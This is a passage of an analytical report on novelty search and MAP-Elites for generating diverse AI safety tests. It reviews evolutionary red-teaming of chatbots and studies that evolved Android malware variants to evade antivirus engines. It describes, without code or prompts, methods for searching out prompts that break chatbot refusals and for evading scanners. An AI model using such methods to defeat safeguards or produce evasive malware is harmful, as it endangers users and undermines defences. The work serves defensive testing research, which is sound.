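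The usual value of k = 15 worked well with every kind of archive Gomes and colleagues tried. Most earlier studies had added only highly novel candidates to the archive, but adding candidates at random gave more successes and more even exploration. They note an earlier argument that an archive of only the most novel candidates may penalise areas that deserve another look. Using no archive was also reasonable if k was small. The worst option was using no archive and comparing each candidate with the entire population.

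Larger changes between parent and child did not produce more varied behaviour, and exploration became less uniform as the mutation rate went up. Two very different networks can drive a robot to the same corner, so testers cannot get varied results just by altering the candidates more. The same may be true of prompts, because a heavily rewritten request can still get the same response.

Other work suggests that the archive can matter far more than it did in these mazes. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, ran novelty search on an artificial problem where all possible behaviours lie along a spiral. A point on an inner turn is close to the neighbouring turns in straight-line distance, so it looks familiar even if it is far away along the curve. Without an archive, the search got trapped around the outer turns. An unlimited archive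 solved this, because the outer turns eventually became so crowded that the inner ones looked novel again.

Archives of 50, 100 and 200 candidates were too small for this to happen, and the search succeeded consistently only when the archive could hold more than 1,000. Yet Lehman and Stanley had limited the archive to 250 in the hard maze and still solved it in all 40 runs. How large the archive must be therefore depends on the problem, particularly on how well the distance measure fits it.

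Salehi and colleagues also question the common explanation that an archive helps by stopping the search from going back to places it has already visited. In their experiments, a large archive helped by sending the search back to such places. An archive used to refresh a test suite might also send the search back to an old kind of test once the newer kinds had become crowded.

### Where the search ends up

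Novelty search has no goal, but Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) argue in *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* that in the long run it behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. In other words, if you divided that space into equal regions, the search would eventually visit each about equally often.

Novelty search is useful because designers usually can't sample behaviours directly. They can write random controllers for a robot, but most of these might leave it turning in circles near the start. Novelty search spreads out the robots' finishing points without anyone needing to know in advance which controllers lead where.

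Uniform sampling also explains why novelty search wanders in large spaces. In one of the mazes that Gomes and colleagues used, 99.5% of the places a robot could reach were irrelevant to reaching the goal. A search that visits all regions equally would use only about one evaluation in 200 on the relevant places.

Novelty search continues after it has visited every region. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) ran it for 1,000 generations in three simulated environments with limited space. They regularly took candidates from the population, produced thousands of variants of each, and measured how much of the space the variants covered and how evenly. Both measures rose and stayed high long after the search had reached the boundaries. They attribute this to some regions always being a little less crowded than others, so the search keeps rewarding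 candidates whose offspring can move around easily.

Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, argues that novelty search does have an objective, which is to build an archive that covers the space without crowding it. In a simplified version of the search in an unbounded five-dimensional space, the archive kept growing but soon stopped covering new territory, as new candidates filled gaps between old ones.

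Unlike ordinary novelty search, the experiment measured distances between the candidates themselves instead of between their behaviours. The reported number of generations to convergence is also hard to interpret, because Wiegand defines crowding by the smallest distances between archive members but estimates it from the largest. The levelling off in coverage does not depend on that estimate. It is a reason to check whether a growing archive is still reaching new kinds of behaviour, since its size alone will not show this.

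### Requiring a minimum standard

One way to limit wandering is minimal criteria novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2010. As Kistemaker and Whiteson describe it, a candidate that fails to meet a minimal criterion gets a novelty score of zero, and every other candidate keeps its normal score. If the criterion is to stay within a ten-by-ten maze, the robot at (30,30) drops from 1,354.5 to zero, while the one at (6,2) still scores 33.

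Lehman and Stanley suggest that evolution can be viewed as a search for many different ways of life that all meet one minimal criterion, which is that the organism reproduces. For test prompts, a minimal criterion might be that a real person could plausibly send them.

Unlike a fitness function, a minimal criterion gives no extra reward for exceeding the standard, so a barely plausible prompt and an entirely natural one compete only on novelty. This leaves much more room for stepping stones, but any below the standard are still lost. If the whole starting population falls below it, every candidate scores zero and selection can't distinguish between them. Gomes and colleagues mention a method that avoids this problem by keeping two populations. Candidates that meet the standard compete on novelty, and the rest compete on how close they are to meeting it.

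Gomes and colleagues tested a variant where the half of the candidates furthest from the goal got no credit for novelty, so the standard rose as the population improved. It beat plain novelty search in the less deceptive mazes but did worse in the highly deceptive ones, probably because robots in dead ends close to the goal raised the standard and eliminated robots taking the long way round. A minimal criterion based on progress towards a goal can therefore bring deception back. In safety testing, requiring every prompt to have already made the model fail could have this effect.

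### Bringing quality back in

Novelty search does not select for improvements to what it finds. It may find a robot that barely reaches the goal and never refine it, because a smoother route to the same place is not novel. *Sparse Reward Exploration via Novelty Search and Emitters* (2021) describes the method as good at exploring but unable to exploit the rewards it finds.

A simple remedy is to reward both novelty and closeness to the goal. Gomes and colleagues found that searches using an equally weighted sum of the two scores reached the goal more often than searches using either score alone. A multi-objective method, which favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both scores, also reached the goal more often than either score alone, and it explored the mazes nearly as evenly as pure novelty search.

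But this still makes all candidates compete on one scale of quality. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, recount Lehman and Stanley's objection that this is like racing butterflies and bacteria against bears and badgers. The bears will win, and the search will reveal little about how fast a butterfly can be.

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition gives each candidate two scores. The first is for novelty, based on the candidate's distance from its 15 nearest neighbours, and the second is for how well it performs relative to those neighbours. For example, a butterfly that is faster than other butterflies does well on the second score, even though it is slower than any bear. A multi-objective algorithm then selects on both scores.

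This produces many kinds of capable candidate in a single run, but it is hard to predict where the search will concentrate. Mouret and Clune point out that local scores are still compared across the whole population. If one butterfly is far faster than its neighbours and one badger is only slightly faster than its own, the search may concentrate on butterflies until the butterfly's lead narrows, and neglect a real improvement among badgers. Early on, when the archive is nearly empty, a candidate's neighbours can also be very unlike it, so a butterfly's speed may be compared with a badger's.

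### One winner in each cell

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune designed as a simpler alternative, fixes the groups in advance. The designer chooses a measure of quality and a few descriptors, then divides each descriptor into ranges to make a grid. For walking robots, quality might be speed, and the grid might have three ranges of height and three of weight, making nine cells. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

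1. Generate some random candidates, and measure the quality and descriptors of each.
2. Put each candidate in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in one cell, keep only the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a modified copy of the candidate in it.
4. Measure the copy's quality and descriptors, and find the cell where it belongs.
5. Keep the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy is better than the current occupant, which it then replaces. Otherwise discard it.
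6. Repeat from step 3 until time runs out or the grid meets some target.

Each new robot competes only with the robot already in its cell of the grid. Suppose the algorithm picks a tall, heavy robot that walks at 4 km/h, and the modified copy is tall, of medium weight and walks at 3 km/h. If the cell for tall, medium-weight robots is empty, the algorithm adds the copy even though it is slower than its parent. If the next copy is short and light and walks at 7 km/h, but the grid already has a short, light robot that walks at 8 km/h, the algorithm discards the copy.

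The occupied cells serve as both archive and parents, so the algorithm needs no separate population. It also takes little compute to run, because it looks up only one cell for each new candidate, whereas novelty search has to find the nearest neighbours in a growing archive.

Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, an ordinary objective-only search and novelty search with local competition. Small neural networks had to recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image, and the grid sorted them by their total connection cost and how modular they were. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than each of the other methods, and filled them with better networks. It even found better networks overall than the objective-only search, probably because the task is deceptive.

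The ancestry of the successful networks supports this explanation. Most had parents in nearby cells, but when Mouret and Clune traced four of them back to their origins, the lineages passed through many parts of the grid. Candidates kept as the best of one kind had become ancestors of successful candidates of another kind.

Mouret and Clune published the comparison as a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment. They could not explain why novelty search with local competition filled fewer cells than random sampling, and said the result needed testing with other settings.

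The grid also grows quickly as descriptors are added. Dividing each descriptor into ten ranges gives 100 cells with two descriptors but a million with six. Designers can avoid this by dividing the space into a chosen number of irregular regions. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) describe this option alongside the regular grid in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, and they acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. In safety testing, each evaluation requires at least one response from the model and a judge to grade it.

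MAP-Elites keeps only one prompt per cell, even when two prompts in the same cell use entirely different tricks. It may also keep a prompt that scored well by luck, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a tester tries every prompt three times. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 2.7% chance of working all three times. If the search tries 100 such prompts in one cell, there is about a 94% chance that at least one will work every time, and the algorithm will keep it. Releasing the best-scoring of twenty chatbots inflates the winner's score in the same way. Testing the winning prompts again on fresh trials would reveal the inflation.

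MAP-Elites is useful only when you can't directly produce a candidate for a chosen cell. Mouret and Clune note that if you could, you might as well go through the cells one by one. A language model can easily write a prompt about a landlord's reference, so a grid of topics may not need an evolutionary search. It is much harder to write a prompt that will make a particular chatbot give a particular kind of bad answer. Rainbow Teaming, an adaptation of MAP-Elites for finding adversarial prompts, searches for the most effective prompt in each cell of a grid.

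### Measuring a collection of candidates

The quality of the best candidate is a poor measure of a search meant to find many kinds. Coverage, the share of cells that the search has filled, measures variety. Mouret and Clune count only cells that can be filled, since a robot of a certain height and weight may be physically impossible. In practice, researchers may not know which cells can be filled, so an empty cell could mean that no such candidate exists or that the search failed to find it.

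Coverage takes no account of quality. The QD-score, short for quality-diversity score, combines the two by adding up the quality of the candidates in all the filled cells. Here are three possible results for the nine-cell grid of walking robots:

| Search | Candidates found | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three robots, at 9, 8 and 8 km/h | 33% | 25 |
| B | Eight robots, all at 5 km/h | 89% | 40 |
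| C | Five robots, all at 8 km/h | 56% | 40 |

Search A found the fastest robot but has the lowest QD-score. Searches B and C have the same QD-score, although B found more kinds of robot and C found faster ones. It therefore makes sense to report coverage alongside the QD-score.

Easy cells can also dominate the total. If tall robots can reach 20 km/h and short ones only 2, doubling the speed of every short robot will barely change the total. Mouret and Clune avoid this with a measure they call global reliability. They divide the quality of each candidate by the best that any search has achieved in the same cell, count unfilled cells as zero, and take the average. A short robot at 2 km/h then counts as much as a tall one at 20. The drawback is that a search's rating can fall later if another search finds something better.

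All these measures depend on how the designer drew the grid. If someone splits every cell into four and fills each new cell with a robot as fast as the one in the original cell, the QD-score quadruples, even though the search has found no faster robots and the new ones may differ only slightly in height and weight.

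## What happened when these methods were used to test virus scanners?

Between 2020 and 2026, a few researchers, most of them at Edinburgh Napier University, used evolutionary search to produce variants of known malware and checked which virus scanners missed them. They were interested in metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code as it spreads but still does the same harm. Their aim was defensive, since vendors can use the missed variants to find weaknesses in their scanners and as training examples. The experiments are analogous to testing a chatbot, with malware variants in place of prompts and a scanner in place of the chatbot.

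### A grid of malware variants

In *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Metamorphic Malware Using MAP-Elites*, Babaagba, Tan and Hart (2020) generated variants of two malicious Android programs. One steals personal information, and the other gives an attacker remote control of the phone. They used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate in each cell of a grid, and measured a variant's quality by the share of 63 antivirus engines that failed to flag it. The grid had 400 cells, from 20 ranges of behavioural similarity to the original program and 20 of structural similarity.

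Structural similarity was an average of several measures of how alike two programs' code is. For behavioural similarity, they ran each program and counted how often it made each of 251 possible requests to the operating system. If a and b are the lists of counts for two programs, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₅₁b₂₅₁) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. Suppose there were only two kinds of request, and the original made 3 of the first and 4 of the second. A variant that made 6 and 8 would score 1 because the proportions are the same, and one that made 4 and 3 would score 0.96.

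Both descriptors measure distance from the original, so two variants that differ from it by the same amount but in unrelated ways can share a cell. Lehman and Stanley's maze search lost stepping stones for a similar reason when its descriptor was distance from the goal.

Each program had ten runs, and each run tried 120 variants. For comparison, Babaagba and colleagues ran a single-objective algorithm 30 times per program, also with 120 evaluations each. Ten of these runs selected for evasion, ten for behaviour unlike the original program's, and ten for code unlike the original's.

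According to the paper's abstract, the MAP-Elites variants evaded 64% to 72% of the engines. The detailed results imply 67% to 72% for the data-stealing program and 79% to 82% for the remote-control program, and the second range is above the one in the abstract. About 40% of the engines already missed the original data-stealing program, and 65% missed the original remote-control program, so the search added roughly 30 percentage points for the first program and 15 for the second.

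| Median result per run | Data theft: MAP-Elites | Data theft: single-objective | Remote control: MAP-Elites | Remote control: single-objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 50% | 6% | 49% | 7% |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Coverage here is a share of the cells that at least one run of either algorithm filled, not of all 400. To calculate precision, Babaagba and colleagues took each cell that a run filled, divided the variant's evasion score by the best score any run achieved in that cell, and averaged the results. Precision differed statistically significantly only for the remote-control program, where the single-objective algorithm scored higher. That algorithm also found the most evasive variant overall, which only 6% of the engines detected.

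### How much of the coverage gap comes from the design

The experiment's design guaranteed much of the large gap in coverage. A MAP-Elites run returned its whole archive, whereas a single-objective run returned one variant, which can fill only one cell. The ten MAP-Elites runs together filled 50 cells for the data-stealing program and 44 for the remote-control program. Three variants in three different cells would cover 6% of 50 cells or 7% of 44, which matches the figures in the table. Each single-objective "run" in the coverage calculation therefore seems to have combined one variant from each of the three goals, and the algorithm's typical score seems to have been the highest possible.

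Pooling the single-objective runs gives a fairer comparison. Their 30 variants could have filled 30 cells but filled only 12 for one program and 14 for the other, so the algorithm repeated itself despite having three different goals and about 3,600 evaluations in total. One MAP-Elites run with 120 evaluations typically filled more than 20 cells.

Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of record-keeping. Each single-objective run kept only one of the variants it tried, and some of the discarded ones might have filled other cells. To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers could have placed on the grid every variant that either algorithm tried, along with 120 randomly generated variants. These would be worth including because random sampling did surprisingly well in Mouret and Clune's experiment.

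Precision also has a weakness. If only one run ever fills a cell, the variant there is automatically the best and scores 1, however poor it is.

The results for individual engines are more informative than either measure. Of the 37 engines that recognised the original data-stealing program, 9 also recognised every MAP-Elites variant, while 12 recognised none. For the remote-control program, 4 of 21 engines recognised every variant and 3 recognised none. The engines that recognised no variants were presumably matching something specific to the original, as in NIST's example of a detector that looks for one filename. Those that recognised every variant must have relied on something the changes left intact.

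### Selecting for novel code

Murali and Velayutham (2022), in *Adapting Novelty towards Generating Antigens for Antivirus systems*, made novelty part of the fitness function. They started from an old computer virus that infects other programs and evolved 20 variants at a time for 300 generations. The variants were meant to work like antigens in a vaccine, giving scanners examples to learn from before the real threat arrives.

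The novelty score compared each variant's code with that of the original virus and the rest of the current population, so it rewarded novel code rather than novel behavior. The alternative fitness function used only a variant's similarity to the original.

By the last generation, the novelty-based search had produced variants that were 48% to 51% similar to the original virus. Variants produced with the rival function were still 97% to nearly 100% similar, so the novelty-based search was compared with one that had barely changed the virus. Murali and Velayutham treat this as evidence of greater diversity. But similarity to the original is a poor measure of how much variants differ from one another, because twenty near-identical programs could all be 50% similar to the same virus.

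By generation 250, the variants evaded over 98% of more than 60 scanners, but only 20 of those scanners had recognised the original virus. Murali and Velayutham don't give evasion figures for the rival function, so readers can't tell how much novelty contributed. They used one virus and one random seed, and did not retrain any scanner.

### Retraining detectors on the variants

In *Improving Classification of Metamorphic Malware by Augmenting Training Data* (2020), Babaagba, Tan and Hart trained malware detectors on 50 harmless apps and 50 malicious programs, then tested them on 30 evolved variants the detectors had not seen. The detectors worked from records of the requests each program made to the operating system. One was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that used the number of requests of each kind, and another was a neural network that used the order of the requests.

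| Malicious programs in the training data | Naive Bayes: unseen variants detected | Neural network: unseen variants detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 existing programs | 40% | 53% |
| 50 evolved variants | 84% | 90% |
| 25 of each | 82% | 62% |

All 30 test programs were malicious, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The naive Bayes detector trained on variants was not flagging everything, because it was right about 95% of the time in cross-validation on a mixture of harmless apps and variants. It also caught all the existing malware. The neural network trained only on variants caught 73% of the existing malware. Adding existing programs to its training data raised this to 91% but made it much worse at detecting new variants.

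The gains are large even for such a small test, but diversity may not have caused them. The training variants came from both MAP-Elites and the single-objective algorithm, and nobody compared a detector trained on varied examples with one trained on the same number of similar examples. The test variants came from the same two algorithms and from malware families already in the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues' duplicates raised benchmark scores in much the same way. A better test would use variants from a different generator, or from a family absent from the training data.

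Babaagba and Wylie (2023), in *An Evolutionary based Generative Adversarial Network Inspired Approach to Defeating Metamorphic Malware*, connected a generator of malware variants to a detector. In principle, this setup could improve both over many rounds, but they never retrained the detector on the variants it missed. The detector was also poor to begin with. Its average training loss was 0.69, the loss a model would get by giving every program a 50% chance of being malicious (−ln(0.5) ≈ 0.69). The experiment therefore can't show what repeated rounds of attack and retraining would achieve.

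### Later results that favour other kinds of search

MAP-Elites lost its apparent advantage in evasion when Babaagba, Wylie and colleagues (2024) tested a multi-objective algorithm, which selects on several scores at once, in *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Automatic Generation of Adversarial Metamorphic Malware*. For a data-stealing program, the variants in the multi-objective algorithm's archive evaded 60% to 73% of 63 antivirus engines. They conclude that this algorithm produced a more evasive range of variants than either the single-objective algorithm or quality-diversity search.

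If the comparison is with the 2020 results, the margin is small. The top of the range is one percentage point above the 72% that MAP-Elites reached, a difference of less than one engine out of 63, and the bottom is below 72%. Scanner vendors also update their signatures constantly, so an unchanged variant's score can differ from one week to the next. A training set also needs variety, and an archive could be more evasive without being more varied.

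Babaagba and Tan (2026) published a larger comparison, *Mitigating Metamorphic Malware Through Adversarial Learning Techniques*, in the journal *Network*. They added a third program, which runs up fraudulent phone charges, and ran a single-objective search ten times for each combination of program and goal. They also recorded each variant's detection pattern, meaning which engines flagged it. The counts of distinct patterns below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

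| Search selected for | Data theft: average evasion | Remote control: average evasion | Billing fraud: average evasion | Distinct detection patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 69.7% | 88.0% | 68.1% | 19 of 26 variants |
| Behaviour unlike the original's | 62.4% | 72.9% | 61.0% | 17 of 24 variants |
| Code unlike the original's | 66.3% | 81.0% | 61.6% | 10 of 26 variants |

Selecting for difference reduced evasion somewhat and did not produce more distinct detection patterns overall, though results varied by program. Selecting for unusual behaviour gave more distinct patterns than selecting for evasion on the data-stealing program (5 of 7 against 3 of 7) but fewer on the billing-fraud program (4 of 8 against 7 of 9). Selecting for unusual code did worst overall, which fits Gomes and colleagues' finding that larger changes to a robot's controller did not produce more varied behaviour.

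None of the searches used an archive, so these results don't count against novelty search itself. The searches rewarded distance from one fixed program, so ten runs could all produce nearly the same distant variant without penalty. This is a reason to compare each new prompt in a safety suite with all the earlier ones, not just the one it came from.

Babaagba and Tan conclude that a search does not have to select for evasion to find evasive variants. Their random baseline suggests a simpler explanation, at least for two of the programs. Variants with a single random change typically evaded 58.5% of engines for the data-stealing program and 61.4% for the billing-fraud program, compared with about 40% and 38% for the originals. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the program at all. Random changes did not help the remote-control program, where selection made a real difference.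 (The paper's summary table gives much lower evasion figures for random variants, 37% to 42%, but these appear to be the shares of engines that *did* detect them.)

They also trained detectors with the evolved variants and report accuracies of up to 93%. But the results tables include no detector trained without the variants, so they cannot show that the variants improved accuracy. Overall accuracy can also be misleading. One neural network labelled all 43 test programs harmless and still scored 63%, because 27 of them were harmless.

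### What carries over to safety suites

The engine-by-engine results are another reason to test a chatbot on altered versions of prompts it already declines. Like a scanner, it may recognise only the original. Some alterations should be random, because simple changes may be enough to show that its refusals are brittle.

The retraining results give some reason to expect that training on missed variants would improve a safety classifier, such as the guardrail models Young tested. But a developer who trained on the new prompts would need others, preferably from a different source, to test whether the improvement generalizes.

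Checking that a variant is still a valid test is much easier for malware than for AI safety tests. Babaagba and Tan ran their 90 final variants in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does, and found that 76 were still malicious. The other 14 would have been useless as tests, because a scanner would have been right to let them through. A sandbox can miss malicious behavior, but the evidence of harm it provides doesn't depend on the scanner's verdict.

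Prompts have no equivalent check. A search might change the sick-note request so that it comes from a clinic receptionist who wants a blank form for the doctors to fill in. The chatbot should now help, but running the prompt again won't show that the test has changed. A person or another model has to judge both whether the chatbot should still decline the request and whether its response is unsafe.

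Mistakes in that judgement would bias the results rather than average out. A search that selects for compliance will favour prompts that have become harmless, since a well-behaved chatbot readily answers them. If the judge still treats these prompts as harmful, the search will accumulate the judge's errors and count them as failures of the model.

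## What makes one safety test behave differently from another?

A tester who uses novelty search to refresh a safety suite must first decide when two tests count as the same. For example, rewording a prompt for a fake sick note makes it look new without changing the request. A prompt for a fake landlord's reference is a different request, but every model that forges the sick note may forge the reference too.

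Testers can describe a prompt in at least four ways:

| Descriptor | What it records | Two tests count as the same if | Extra responses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The words or meaning of the prompt | The texts are similar | None |
| Labels | Categories such as the type of hazard | They have the same labels | None |
| Response | What the tested model says or does | The model reacts in the same way | None |
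| Outcome pattern | Which models in a panel pass and which fail | The same models fail both | At least one from every other model in the panel |

### Describing the prompt

Testers usually compare wording with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, use embeddings to search for prompts that make chatbots and in-car assistants fail. The search rewards a new prompt for causing a failure and for being far from the nearest prompt in an archive of those that have already caused failures. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the text of prompts to sort them into species.

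Comparing embeddings takes little compute, but a large change in wording may affect the response much less than a small one. If a sick-note prompt names an invented clinic instead of a real one, its embedding will barely change, but the right response may change from refusing to helping.

Labels are easier to interpret. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) defines an attack's behaviour as its risk category, such as violent crime, plus its style, such as role play. A tester can easily see which combinations are missing. However, labels capture only the differences somebody thought of in advance, and testing every combination is slow. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features with five values each give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days to run at five seconds per test.

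A language model can also place a text on a scale. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a model judges whether a story's ending is happy or tragic, and its confidence in the answer gives the story's position. Equal differences in confidence did not match equal differences between stories, so the researchers made the grid's cells narrower towards the ends of the scale. This descriptor measures the text itself, which is what a story-writing search is meant to vary, whereas a safety test uses the prompt only to get a response.

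Most quality-diversity work on language models describes the prompt rather than the model's response, even when it uses the word "behaviour". In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ran MAP-Elites on a "behavioral space" with two axes: how indirectly the request is phrased and how much authority the prompt's writer claims. Judges score the model's responses for harm, and those scores affect which prompt is kept in each cell, but the responses do not affect which cell a prompt belongs to.

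Their results show why this matters. The search filled 72% of the 625 cells for GPT-5-Mini, more than for either of the other models, but no response scored above the threshold for a failure. For GPT-OSS-20B it filled only 36% of the cells, and 146 of them held failures. High coverage therefore meant that the search had written many kinds of prompt, and said nothing about how varied the responses were. The QD-score is no better a guide. GPT-5-Mini's is 213.2 and GPT-OSS-20B's is 165.8, because hundreds of middling harm scores add up to more than a smaller number of high ones. (Munshi and colleagues describe GPT-5-Mini's QD-score as the lowest of the three, but their own table contradicts this.)

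Lehman and Stanley's original method compared robots by where they stopped. A grid of prompt styles departs from that method because it is more like sorting robots by their controllers.

### Describing the response

The tested model's behavior is the closest equivalent to a robot's stopping place. A chatbot might refuse the sick-note request, offer a blank template, write a note from an invented clinic or produce a complete forgery. For an agent, the descriptor could be its sequence of actions, much as Babaagba and colleagues described malware by its requests to the operating system.

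Munshi and colleagues already had the data for a descriptor of this kind. Their judges scored each response on ten categories of harm, including fraud, malware and privacy violation, but the search used only the highest score. Using all ten scores would have separated a response that helps with fraud from one that reveals private information.

Responses also contain a lot of irrelevant detail. A forged sick note and a forged reference have different embeddings because they are about different things, so comparing responses can amount to comparing topics with a lot of extra computation. Kistemaker and Whiteson's search failed more often when they added irrelevant points to its descriptor, and including a response's length or tone could have the same effect here. A descriptor taken from one model also reflects that model's quirks, but a suite has to be useful for comparing many models.

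### Valuing a test for the models it tells apart

Research on coevolution suggests another approach. In coevolution, two populations evolve together, such as chess players and the opponents that test them. A search that rewards opponents only for winning may produce players who are good at one part of the game and poor at the rest.

De Jong and Pollack (2004), in *Ideal evaluation from coevolution*, instead value a test for the learners it tells apart. An earlier version of the work, *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function* (2003), gives the definition and credits the underlying notion to Ficici. If G(a, e) is learner a's result on test e, the test distinguishes a from b when:

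G(a, e) > G(b, e)

A test that learner a passes and learner b fails makes a different distinction from one with the opposite results. De Jong and Pollack call a set of tests complete if it makes every distinction between the learners that any possible test could make. For n learners, a complete set needs at most n² tests, since one test is enough for each ordered pair.

Comparing learners on a complete set of tests provably gives the same preferences as comparing them directly on the hidden qualities that matter. The proof assumes that any real advantage shows up on some test and that no test shows a false advantage. Safety tests do not meet the second condition, because a judge's mistake or an unlucky response can make one model look safer than another when it isn't.

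Many tests are duplicates when you compare their results. De Jong's essay *The challenge of accurate evaluation* gives the example of a small game of Nim, in which players take matches from two rows and whoever takes the last match wins. The game has 144 strategies, but removing those with identical results leaves only six for the first player and nine for the second.

### Ranking agents on an obstacle course

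Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, built a novelty measure on this idea. POET is an algorithm that invents obstacle courses for simulated walkers while training walkers to cross them. The original version compared courses by features such as the roughness of the ground and the height of the stumps. Wang and colleagues objected that this confined the search to differences the designers had already thought of. Their replacement works as follows:

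1. Run every current and archived walker on the new course.
2. Cap very high and very low scores, since differences among complete failures or easy successes don't matter.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, scaled from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Measure the distance between this list of ranks and the lists for other courses, and average the distances to the five nearest.

A walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but it ranks first on a course with high stumps because it can step over them. The stump course counts as a new kind of challenge because it reverses the order of the walkers. A course that was harder for every walker but left their order unchanged would not count as new.

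The same measure could work for safety tests, with models in place of walkers. A single pass or fail per model produces too many ties for a useful ranking, so testers would need each model's failure rate over repeated runs or over a group of similar prompts. If they have only one result per model, comparing the passes and failures directly is simpler.

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, come close to doing this. They evolve language models alongside the tasks that test them, and describe each model by the tasks it passes and fails. Grouping these results by task instead of by model would show which models pass and fail each task. However, they check a new task's novelty by comparing its embedding with those of earlier tasks and asking a language model to judge the closest matches.

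### An example with five models

Suppose a tester runs three prompts on five models, writing 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Prompts A and B both have the pattern 11000, meaning only the first two models fail. Prompt C has the pattern 00011. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of models whose results differ. A new prompt's novelty is its average distance from the two nearest prompts in the archive.

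| New prompt | Pattern | Distance from A and B | Distance from C | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy of A | 11000 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| New kind of test | 01101 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prompt that every model passes | 00000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt that every model fails | 11111 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The descriptor correctly gives the reworded copy no credit. But it gives a lot of credit to the last two prompts, which don't distinguish between any of the models, and it would give a score of 2 even to a question about the capital of France.

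A minimal criterion fixes this by requiring at least one model to fail each test and at least one to pass it. Wang and colleagues similarly reject courses that are too hard or too easy for the current walkers, and Dai and colleagues remove tasks that no model solves. A prompt that every model fails may be an important safety finding, so a tester should record it even though it can't guide this kind of search.

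Counting new distinctions also gives no credit to the prompts that every model passes or fails, since they don't separate any models. Five models form 20 ordered pairs, and prompts A and C together distinguish 12 of them. B adds none, and the new kind of test adds four.

### Why noise looks new

Suppose a prompt is so ambiguous that each model's result is a coin flip. Its pattern will differ from any fixed pattern in 2.5 places on average. Of the 32 patterns it could produce, 11 would score 3, the highest novelty possible with this archive. A search that tries three such prompts has a 72% chance of finding one that looks as novel as the genuinely new test. The minimal criterion hardly helps, because 30 of the 32 patterns contain both a pass and a failure and so meet it.

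Repeated sampling makes noise easier to recognise. If the tester runs each prompt ten times on each model and records failure rates, every coin-flip prompt will have rates near 50%. Two coin-flip prompts will then differ by a total of about 0.9 across the five models, instead of 2.5. The first coin-flip prompt will still look new, because 50% is halfway between a consistent pass and a consistent failure.

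The tester therefore needs to combine repeated runs with a stricter criterion. If at least one model must fail eight or more of its ten runs and at least one must pass eight or more, only about 5% of coin-flip prompts will qualify, and retesting should remove most of those. But this rule also rejects a prompt that one model fails 30% of the time and the others never fail. A statistical test for differences between the models' failure rates could keep that prompt, but it would need more runs.

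The amount of noise depends heavily on the judge. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to the same models more than once. The median model got a different result on 2.8% of items on a benchmark scored by a classifier, and on 25% on one scored by text similarity. At these rates, rerunning prompt A would change an average of 0.14 of its five results with the classifier and 1.25 with the similarity measure, so with the noisier judge even an exact copy would look somewhat new.

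Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how sharply each item separates safer models from less safe ones. A prompt that models pass or fail at random scores low on this measure, but so does a test that generally safe models fail and less safe models pass, which may reveal a new kind of weakness. Testers can tell the two apart only by running them repeatedly, not by choosing the items that best separate models.

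### Same pattern, different cause

Two prompts can have the same outcome pattern for unrelated reasons. With five models there are only 30 patterns that contain both a pass and a failure, so coincidences are inevitable. If only the first two models forge sick notes and give dangerous medical advice, a search that compares only patterns will treat the two problems as one. Searching separately within each hazard category would keep both.

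Larger panels of models reduce coincidences and can reveal differences that average scores hide. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They found 41 pairs of models whose estimated abilities were too close for a 40-item test to tell them apart on any benchmark. Yet the median pair differed on 1,052 of roughly 5,000 items. Some of those differences must be noise, but others probably reflect real differences in where the models fail.

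Tests can also produce similar patterns of results because they are scored the same way. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation in the models' abilities across eight benchmarks. One factor, which they call contextual harm, links a benchmark of harmful requests with one about health. These are the only two of the eight that use string matching to score responses. The link could partly come from the scoring method, especially since keyword matching and a language-model judge gave such different results in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

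Factors like these could serve as a learned descriptor. A tester could describe a prompt by how strongly it depends on each factor instead of comparing 192 separate results. This would smooth out some of the noise. But the factors come from existing tests, so they may miss the weaknesses that a new test is meant to find. The number of factors is also uncertain, because some of the statistical criteria favoured two.

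### Measuring a whole collection

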